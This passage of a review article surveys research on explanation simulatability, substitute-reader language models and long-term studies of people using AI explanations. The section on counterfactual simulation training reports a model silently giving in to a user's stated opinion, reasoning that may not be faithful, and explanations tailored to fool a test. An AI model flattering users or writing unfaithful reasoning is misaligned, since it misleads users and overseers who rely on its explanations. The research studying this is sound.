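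First impressions may also affect how much practice people get at reading explanations. Among students who had explanations, those who saw the weaknesses first reported using the explanations less. Someone who gives up on a tool early may never learn to read its explanations well, even if they are good.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, the 713-participant study mentioned earlier, found much smaller effects. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box marking where a fictional AI had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. In the first experiment, the AI's accuracy over 40 photographs rose from 40% to 80%, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%.

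The three groups were almost identical in the accuracy of their own boxes and in their ratings of the AI. Order had its clearest effect on difficult photographs where the AI's box was wrong. On these, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had been updated between two sessions. The AI's accuracy in the first session had no effect on how much people agreed with it in the second.

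Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Participants in the face study could check every box by eye, and the task required them to respond to each one. The students had to watch videos to check the search results and would have had trouble noticing a relevant video the tool missed. They also chose which searches to run and which videos to open, so an early impression of the tool could affect how much of it they saw later. In the face study, everyone in a group saw the same photographs in the same order.

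The studies also measured different things. The students estimated how well the tool recognized particular objects, whereas participants in the face study rated the AI's overall accuracy and trustworthiness. The 2022 study was also much smaller, so its estimates are less certain.

Ease of checking is a plausible explanation because it also fits the results within individual studies. In the face study, the effect on agreement appeared on photographs in which the face was hard to find. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got feedback resisted an adviser that was never right much better when they were confident of their own answer. People seem to rely on their impression of the source when they can't judge the case themselves, and that impression may be more or less favorable than the source's record justifies.

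### Reliance with and without feedback

When people have feedback, changes in their reliance mostly show that they have learned how often the source is right. Knowing this can help the loan officer, since a model with a good record will usually be right about the next application too. But it doesn't make her better at reading rationales, and it can leave her less prepared for cases where a reliable model is wrong.

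Without feedback, a change in reliance is even harder to interpret. It could reflect tiredness, early impressions, or errors that people spotted for themselves. Growing skill could lower or raise reliance, but growing suspicion could also lower it, and growing complacency could also raise it.

In either case, a study shows that readers have gained skill only if the gap widens between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If readers get feedback, the source's track record should also give no clue to which answers are right. Researchers could train people with feedback on a model that is right half the time, then test them without feedback on rationales from an unfamiliar model. If these readers told right answers from wrong ones better than untrained readers did, they would have learned something about rationales that they could use without knowing the source.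 Researchers would still need to change the surface cues to find out whether people were following the arguments.

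## Language models as substitute readers

People carry what they learn in one trial into the next, which makes their rising scores hard to interpret. A language model used as a substitute reader avoids this problem. Its weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while it is in use, and a new prompt contains nothing from earlier ones unless the researchers include it. Researchers can therefore test the same model with and without an explanation, in either order, without a learning effect. They can also hold skill constant by using one model throughout, or vary it by choosing a weaker or stronger one.

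Substitute readers also make much larger studies practical. In the study of GPT-4's rationales described earlier, 28 people made 700 predictions with the rationales. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models predict the answers of 18 other models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with and without explanations. The five models made about 1.26 million predictions in total.

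### The procedure

The usual test for written rationales comes from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. It is a form of counterfactual simulation:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork.
2. A language model writes related questions that the rationale might settle, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
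3. A reader infers from the rationale how the first model will answer each question, or says that the rationale doesn't settle it.
4. The first model answers the related questions. GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find.
5. The researchers calculate precision, the share of settled questions on which the reader's inference was right.

The third step is laborious for people, so Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could do it. On factual yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27. Human readers disagreed so often on that task that their level of agreement was easy to match. The older GPT-3 scored only 0.06.

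Human readers' inferences about the factual questions were right roughly 80% of the time. Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with how plausible people found a rationale, so training models to write rationales that people like may not make the models easier to predict.

Precision doesn't show how well the reader would have done without the rationale. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured accuracy both ways and divided the gain by the room for improvement:

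normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Their questions came from tables of real data, for example on heart disease, and each related question changed at most two features of the original. Explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. But for each model they checked, all five readers were wrong after reading roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

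### Solving the task instead of reading the explanation

A reader can also score well by solving the model's task themselves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) tested how much substitute readers depend on explanations in forward simulation. The readers saw 20 texts with a classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 20 new texts. Some also received explanations in the form of highlighted words, written rationales, or "concepts", which are themes that a program extracts from the classifier's internal calculations.

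The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, as in Hase and Bansal's design, so a reader that always predicted the right answer would score only 50%. But a reader that saw only the task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several sets of texts. Even if it matched all of the classifier's right outputs, it must also have matched at least 40% of the wrong ones. Presumably both models got some of the same texts wrong.

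Balancing right and wrong outputs therefore doesn't protect against a reader who shares the model's mistakes. The same could happen with people. If the bank trained its model on its own staff's decisions, a loan officer trained like those staff might predict the model's errors because she would make them too.

Explanations changed the predictions very little. For short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", while another gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", but readers averaged 71.2% with either method. Three of the four substitute readers gained slightly from explanations, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with them. Telling readers to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

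The clearest gains came on texts that are hard to classify, such as comments expressing anger or annoyance, where readers can rely less on classifying the text themselves. The results don't prove that readers ignored the explanations, because the explanations may have contained little useful information. All four readers were fairly small models working without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might behave differently.

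The earlier *ConSim* study introduced one remedy, which is to hide the class names. "Surgeon" becomes "Class_0", and the reader has to work out what the label means from the examples and explanations. The 2026 paper tested this remedy with a deliberately empty explanation that gave the predicted class as the reason for the prediction. This explanation beat every real method, although it revealed only that Class_0 means "surgeon" and nothing about why the classifier chose it.

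Suppose the bank's model displayed only a 0 or a 1, and a colleague told the loan officer that 1 means "decline". Her predictions would improve greatly, but she would know nothing more about how the model judges applicants. A placebo explanation wouldn't expose this problem because it doesn't reveal the code. The paper recommends adding a baseline that reveals the code, more cases where the model errs, and tasks that readers can't easily solve themselves.

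### One explanation with opposite effects

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported explanations that helped some readers and hurt others. They built a system that searches for odd behavior in language models, edits the prompt, and measures whether the behavior changes. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B was given a short piece of code that generates random numbers between 2 and 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts.

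The researchers used the findings of thousands of such investigations to train two other models, one small and one large, to explain their own odd behavior. Five substitute readers, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change a model's behavior, once with only the original conversation and once with the model's explanation as well.

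Before training, neither model's explanations helped any of the readers. After training, both models' explanations helped the weak readers and made the strong readers worse.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the explanations' content, which included confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Strong readers could already predict a lot from the conversation, so the explanations had less room to help them and more room to mislead them. Suppose, for illustration, that following the explanations leads to the right prediction 70% of the time. A reader who would score 60% alone gains 10 points by following them, while a reader who would score 80% alone loses 10.

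The strong models evidently gave the claims too much weight, unlike Guo and colleagues' ideal reader. A loan officer could make the same mistake as she gets to know the bank's model. The same rationales that help her in the first week could lead her to worse decisions two months later.

That is an extrapolation, since the experiment compared different models rather than one reader before and after practice. Strong and weak models also differ in both background knowledge and ability to interpret an explanation, and the experiment can't separate the two. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested did help on average, perhaps because predicting a decision from a few listed features is easier than predicting odd behavior in long conversations.

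The choice of reader matters for negative results too. Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and found that none of them improved predictions. All the readers in that test were strong models (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), so the tools might still help a weaker reader. But the descriptions may have contained too little useful information to help any reader. For edits that did change the behavior, one tool's descriptions included the cause of the change in only 0.6% of cases.

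### Training a model to be predictable

Chen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could use the scores of substitute readers to train models. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts did this with a model's step-by-step reasoning.

In the main setting, the researchers added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer B. A substitute reader saw the question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicted what the model would have answered without the hint. Training rewarded reasoning that led to a correct prediction. When the reasoning misled the reader, an untrained copy of the model rewrote it, making up to ten attempts, and the researchers trained the model on a version that led the reader to the correct prediction. They trained the model only to write reasoning that showed when a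 hint had changed its answer, not to resist hints.

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader detected 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer before the model was trained. After the training, the reader detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her without mentioning her opinion. Afterwards, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

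Training helped much less in other settings. With hints against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, a combined score for detection and avoiding false alarms rose only from 53% to 57%. With ordinary related questions and no hints, the reader's accuracy rose by about 2 points.

Some of those small gains didn't come from the reasoning. Hase and Potts also used a reader that saw the model's answers but not its reasoning. This reader's accuracy rose too on two of the four sets of questions, so the model's answers had become easier to predict. On a fifth set, which tests general knowledge, training brought no improvement. Similarly, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) had found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries much more than its medical suggestions, which depend more on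 knowledge than on skill.

### Greater faithfulness or a better fit

In studies of people, the explanations usually stay the same while the reader learns, whereas in this kind of training the reader is fixed and the explanations change to suit it. The reader's score can rise because the reasoning has become more faithful, or because the model has learned to write what this particular reader responds to.

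The admission about the donut probably gives the reader correct information about what the model would have answered without the hint. It is also the kind of direct statement that the rewriting process was designed to produce, and a reader can use it without following the rest of the reasoning. The text describes the model first judging the act inconsiderate and then changing its mind, but that may not have happened.

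In one variation of the experiment, a model tailored its explanations to the test. Hase and Potts put the hint in the related question instead of the original one and rewarded the model for explaining in advance how it would respond. The model's input didn't show which hint was coming, so its explanations included guesses and discussed hints that were in neither question.

Length is another possible sign of fit. When the researchers used rewards without rewriting, the average reasoning grew from 137 words to 187. With rewriting, it stayed at about 133 words, and the reader did better on hints that hadn't appeared in training. The extra words were therefore unnecessary, though they may have contained useful information.

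Other results suggest that the model learned more than a trick. Training on one set of questions raised the combined score by 28 to 47 points on three other sets. The method also worked with more than one substitute reader. But the same reader scored the reasoning in training and in the test, so these experiments don't show whether reasoning trained for one reader would help another substitute reader or a person.

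In the August study, the models learned from the findings of investigations and not from a reader's scores, yet their explanations still suited some readers and not others. The training would have looked successful if Gemma-3-12B had been the only reader, and harmful if Opus 4.8 had been.

### Feature attributions and written rationales

Substitute readers also make it easy to compare very different explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small language models answer questions about encyclopedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without seeing an explanation of the first answer.

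Some explanations were feature attributions, which identify the parts of the passage that most influenced the answer. The researchers put these into words with a fixed template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences"). Other explanations were rationales that the models wrote themselves. The table gives the change in the share of exactly correct predictions, as a range across the three models.

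| Explanation | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Most influential words | −1.1 to +0.6 |

Fluent wording didn't help. A quoted sentence in a stiff template was worth far more than a smooth paraphrase of the attribution.

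Most of the benefit of the step-by-step reasoning came from information about the passage. Reading two models' own reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy at predicting them by 20.3 points on average. Reading a third model's reasoning instead, Llama's, still raised it by 18.2 points on average, so about nine tenths of the benefit didn't depend on reading the right model's reasoning.

Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check, comparing each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger, so explanations can contain some information specific to the model that wrote them.

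In a kind of withdrawal test, the June study also trained small "student" models to imitate the question-answering models, some from answers alone and some from answers and explanations, and then tested the students on new questions without explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently made the students better imitators. The quoted sentences had helped in the first test, but their benefit didn't carry over to this one, much like that of the local formulas in *Incremental XAI*.

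### From substitute readers to people

These tests would be more useful if models and people produced similar results. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues repeated one user study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions. How closely the models matched people depended partly on how much memory the researchers gave them.

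In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 models on adapted versions of five user studies. They argue that a model can rank explanations correctly even when its average scores are wrong. A model is sure to rank two explanations correctly if its errors for the two differ by less than the gap between the human averages.

That gap is often small. In one of the five studies, people who learned about blood alcohol from three kinds of material scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, so if the model's errors differed by about 2 points between two neighboring materials, their order could reverse. Asking one model the same question many times also doesn't reproduce the differences among people, such as the split between participants who understood Baer and colleagues' heatmaps and those who kept guessing.

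Language models may be worst at imitating how human readers learn. In the study that required five rounds of trial and feedback, 12 of the 14 models leaned toward the human ranking, but only five did so clearly. Kenny and colleagues found that the models had trouble using feedback from earlier rounds, although the small differences between the human results also made the human ranking hard to reproduce.

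Testing a series of increasingly strong models doesn't show how a person improves with practice. Researchers could imitate practice more closely by adding past cases to one model's prompt a few at a time, but they would still have to check the model's learning curve against people's.

A reader that doesn't learn can better show whether the explanations have changed. The bank could save the loan officer's cases from her first week and two months later, and give both sets to the same version of a language model, with and without the rationales. If the rationales help the model more in the later set, they have probably become more informative, or the cases have changed. If they help the model equally in both sets while the officer's own benefit has grown, the change is more likely to be in her. This check works only if the model uses the rationales, so the bank would also need to confirm that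 the model's predictions get worse when the rationales come from the wrong applications.

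## Studies of people using explanations over weeks and months

The bank could run that check only if it had kept the officer's cases and scores for two months. Researchers rarely have such records. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* points out that studies that follow people over repeated use mostly examine trust and reliance, which don't show whether people's own reasoning has improved.

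### Trust over days and years

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 ride-hail and food delivery drivers a tool that recommended when to work. The drivers, who worked for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash, used it on 7 days within a 14-day period. The tool estimated earnings for each hour of the week and highlighted the hours that best suited the driver's availability and goals.

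The researchers compared four versions. The first showed average earnings for the week and for each hour, and the second replaced the weekly total with daily totals. The third added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure to each estimate. The fourth gave the same ranges in more cautious wording, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

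Drivers' trust and willingness to rely on the tool depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were. Ranges raised trust, although the researchers had expected them to lower it by making errors more visible. Finer-grained estimates and the cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they had little trust in it. The version with cautious wording used it for every estimate, so drivers couldn't use the wording to judge which estimates to believe.

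The ranges showed how much earnings vary, but they didn't explain how the tool reached its estimates. The study measured trust and reliance, not whether drivers became better at planning their week.

*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on repeated legal decisions that varied the AI's accuracy and whether its explanations were human-like. In a follow-up with a similar design, participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases, each time before and after seeing the AI's advice. According to *Open Questions*, this work found that trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of errors. The estimates people made before seeing the advice could also show whether their own judgment was improving, but the outcomes were trust and reliance. Judging 20 cases also gives people much less experience than weeks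 of ordinary work would.

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2025) studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. The experts had come to trust the system while recognizing its faults, and their trust depended on transparency and consistency as well as performance. But a study that begins after several years of use would miss anyone who disliked the system enough to leave.

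The shortest of the field studies relied entirely on participants' ratings. Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, recruited 25 physicians and four medical students in Portugal to use an AI assistant on five working days within two weeks. The assistant answers clinical questions and cites its sources. Participants gave it an average of 4.27 out of 5 for saving time and 4.16 for improving their decisions. The researchers did not check the decisions or include a comparison group. All nine authors list the company behind the assistant as an affiliation.

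### A year in radiation oncology

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study with repeated observation. It followed 42 professionals for 12 months in a hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. The group included oncologists, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who plan how to deliver radiation to the tumor. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people thought aloud while working.

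Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly, but after a few months some staff became uneasy. "My intuition is rusting," said one senior oncologist. A dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand often stopped after one or two because the AI's plan looked good enough. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without the AI.

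There is little evidence of an actual loss of skill. During one workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch. They report that this took the dosimetrists longer than it used to, but give no times and no earlier measurement for comparison. The interviews can't track individual change either, because each of the 24 was with a different person. Many clinicians had also been wary of AI from the start, which may have affected what they noticed and reported.

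The tool originally gave staff little idea of why it recommended a plan. When staff asked for more explanation, Ehsan and colleagues added a display of who had done what on a case, when and why. The display covered coworkers' reasons more than the AI's. It may have helped staff decide when to rely on the AI, but the study can't show whether anyone became better at reading explanations.

One physicist started something close to a skill test. Each week, team members tried to predict the AI's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. This task is called forward simulation, and a year of those guesses would have shown whether the team's understanding of the AI was growing or fading. The paper describes the bet only as a way to keep people sharp and doesn't report any scores.

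### Skill among chess players

Only one of these projects, *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024), measured skill on a large scale. It analyzed 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against computer programs on the chess site Lichess. After a game, players can ask a chess engine to grade each of their moves and show them the best alternative. This is closer to feedback than to explanation, because players learn which move was better but have to work out why for themselves.

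The researchers measured skill by the accuracy of people's moves, on a scale that goes up to 100. They scored all the games with the same version of the engine, so changes to the site over the years couldn't affect the scale. This is a good precaution for any long study.

Players' total use of the feedback had no relationship with how well they played later. However, each loss they analyzed was associated with a gain of about 0.05 points in later accuracy, and each win they analyzed with a drop of the same size. Players asked for feedback after about 21% of wins but only 11% of losses.

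Riedl and Bogert then tried to remove the effect of motivation, since keen players may analyze more of their losses and would improve anyway. They used two factors that should affect whether someone uses the feedback without affecting skill directly: whether the player had already discovered the feature, and how many games other people had analyzed that day. With this correction, neither feedback on losses nor feedback on wins had an effect.

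The correction is weaker evidence than random assignment, because keen players probably discover the feature sooner, so the first factor may itself depend on motivation. But the concern behind the correction applies equally to explanations. A loan officer who opens the rationale after every mistake is probably more determined to improve than one who never does. If her scores rise faster, the reason may be her determination rather than the rationales.

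The table sets out what each project can say about explanations and skill.

| Study | People and period | What users saw | Skill measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 51 gig drivers, 7 days of use within 14 | Earnings estimates, some with ranges | No, trust and reliance |
| *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* | Repeated legal decisions | Advice with human-like or other explanations | No, trust |
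| *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* | Logistics experts, several years | Output of a planning system | No, experts' accounts |
| Ehsan and colleagues | 42 professionals, 12 months | Treatment plans, later with colleagues' reasons | Only informally |
| Riedl and Bogert | 52,251 players, up to 50 games each | Grades for moves and better alternatives | Yes, move accuracy |
| Corga da Silva and colleagues | 29 clinicians and students, 5 days | Answers with cited sources | No, self-ratings |

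### Departures, delegation and updates

Even with a good measure of skill, a rising average over several months is hard to interpret, because it may not cover the same people throughout. Suppose 100 loan officers start using the bank's rationales. The rationales raise the scores of 60 officers by 10 points each and don't change the scores of the other 40. Three months later, 10 of the first group and 30 of the second have stopped using them.

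| Officers | Benefit per officer | Users in week 1 | Users in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped by the rationales | 10 points | 60 | 50 |
| Not helped | 0 points | 40 | 10 |
| Average benefit | | 6.0 points | 8.3 points |

The average benefit has risen by more than a third, although the rationales are the same and nobody has learned anything. Even if each remaining officer's benefit had fallen by one point, the average would still have risen, to 7.3.

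In the physician pilot, the average rating for decision support rose from 4.07 on the first day to 4.25 on the fifth, while the number of people giving ratings fell from 27 to 12. If the 12 who remained had also averaged 4.25 on the first day, the other 15 would have averaged 3.93, and their absence would explain the whole rise. Corga da Silva and colleagues found no significant change among the ten people who gave ratings on all five days.

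Missing answers matter even more for the study's final result. Sixteen people rated how likely they were to recommend the assistant, and 13 of them gave it a 9 or 10. None were critics, so the score, which is the percentage of 9s and 10s minus the percentage of critics, was 81. If the 13 people who didn't answer were neutral, the score would fall to 45, and if they were all critics, it would fall to zero.

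Following only those who stay removes this distortion, but it leaves out the people the explanations didn't help. It also doesn't correct for changes in which cases people examine. The oncology staff approved routine plans quickly and examined unusual ones more carefully. If a loan officer does the same, the rationales may seem to become more useful to her. Suppose they improve her judgment by 2 points on simple applications and 12 on difficult ones. The average benefit is 7 points while she reads them for equal numbers of each, but 12 once she reads them only for difficult applications. To avoid this, researchers would have to give her the same mix of test cases each time, including ones she would normally approve with little scrutiny.

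The system can also change during a study. Riedl and Bogert counted 42 major updates to Lichess in about two and a half years, 24 of which affected the analysis feature. Players took an average of 53 days to reach 50 games against the computer programs, long enough for two or three major updates. Ehsan and colleagues changed the display themselves partway through their study, so they can't cleanly separate the effect of the added information from that of a few more months of practice.

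### The same version for old and new users

Companies that test changes to websites have a similar problem. They usually run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the existing version or a new one and compare the two groups. Showing more ads may bring in more money in a short test, but over several months people may learn to ignore the ads.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, a summary of their paper *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they measured this learning at Google. They first checked that two groups of users were alike, then ran an A/B test with the same users for about three months, and then gave both groups the same version. Because everyone now saw the same thing, any remaining difference in behavior had to come from what people had experienced during the trial.

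This design gives no result until the trial ends, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a second comparison. Every day, they took a new random sample of people who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. They compared these people with the long-term users to track learning as it happened. People's willingness to click on ads changed quickly at first and then leveled off. Such studies led Google to cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years.

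Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a simple form of the method with three groups and two periods. One group keeps the old version throughout. Another has the new version throughout, and the last switches to it in the second period. The estimate of learning is then:

learning = average of long-term users − average of new users

Both averages come from the second period, when the two groups use the same version. An update or a busy season affects both groups, so it creates a difference between them only if it affects experienced users differently.

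Random assignment is essential because, as Sadeghi and colleagues warn, people who have used a product on the most days are likely to be its most loyal users. Comparing them with new users would confuse the effects of learning with those of loyalty. Heavy and light users of chess feedback similarly differ in motivation.

### Working it through for explanations

To apply this to rationales, the bank could randomly divide its loan officers into three groups. All of them see applications and the model's decisions during their normal work, but only one group has rationales from the start. Another gets them in the third month, just before the second test, and the last never gets them. In each test, everyone predicts the model's decisions on the same new applications. Suppose these are the scores:

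| Group | Week 1 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales throughout | 65 | 80 |
| Rationales only from month 3 | 60 | 71 |
| No rationales | 60 | 68 |

The first group has improved by 15 points, but the group without rationales has also improved by 8, perhaps because its members have learned how the model tends to behave. New users of the rationales score 3 points more than people without them (71 − 68). Long-term users score 9 points more than new users (80 − 71), and this difference estimates how much people have learned from using the rationales for three months.

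Sadeghi and colleagues also propose a simpler version without the middle group, which is equivalent to the difference-of-gains formula. Here it would give (80 − 65) − (68 − 60) = 7 points. This is 2 points too low because the immediate benefit of the rationales has fallen from 5 points to 3. An update may have made the rationales less informative, or officers who know the model well may need them less. The simpler version subtracts that fall from its estimate of the users' learning, while the comparison with new users keeps the two separate.

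The 9 points still combine different kinds of learning. Officers may have become better at reading rationales, or the rationales may have taught them facts about the model that they would remember even without the rationales. The bank could separate the two by adding a withdrawal test for all three groups. Google's researchers did something similar when they returned both groups to the old version.

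If the first group now scores 72 and the group that never had rationales still scores 68, about 4 of the 9 points remain without the rationales. The other 5 depend on having them on the screen. This split is valid only if the two kinds of learning add up, and they may not if, for example, knowing the model makes its rationales easier to read.

### What the comparison leaves open

Those 5 points might still come from users learning a surface cue such as hedging, because the comparison with new users doesn't separate learning a cue from other learning. To find out, the bank would need to run the earlier tests that change the cues or the content.

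New users' first reactions can also distort the result. Microsoft once tested a change to a news page that made a button open the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the effect shrank quickly over the following days. Sadeghi and colleagues think people were clicking repeatedly because they expected the old behavior. Officers seeing rationales for the first time might open many out of curiosity, or find them distracting. If distraction lowers their scores for a few days, the long-term users will appear to have learned more than they have. Giving new users a short introduction before the test would reduce this problem but also teach them something.

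Dropout can also bias the comparison, because the long-term group has had three months to lose members and the new group hasn't. Researchers studying clicks can count an absent user as zero clicks, but a bank can't treat an officer who has resigned as having got every prediction wrong. If it averages only the officers who remain, it has to assume that similar people left each group, which won't be true if bad rationales drove some of them away. The bank should at least test everyone it originally assigned who still works there, including officers who have stopped reading the rationales.

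Officers also talk to each other, so someone about to see the rationales for the first time may already have heard from a colleague that the hedged ones are usually wrong. The new group would then start with some of the skill that experienced officers have learned, and the estimate of learning would be too small. The bank could assign whole branches instead of individuals, but it would then need many branches.

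A more basic problem arises if the bank's model uses past conversations to adapt its rationales to each officer, because long-term and new users then see different rationales even with the same version installed. The difference between the two groups would reflect the model's adaptation to the officers as well as what the officers have learned about the model. One solution is to base the adaptation only on each officer's behavior before the trial and keep it fixed from then on.

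The method also requires many people. One of the experiments that Sadeghi and colleagues report had about 300,000 users in each group. A website records clicks automatically, whereas testing skill takes up people's working time and requires cases with known answers. If officers' scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Dividing the oncology study's 42 participants into three groups of 14 would give a standard error of about 3.8 points. A 9-point difference would probably still be visible, but the 3-point benefit to new users would not.
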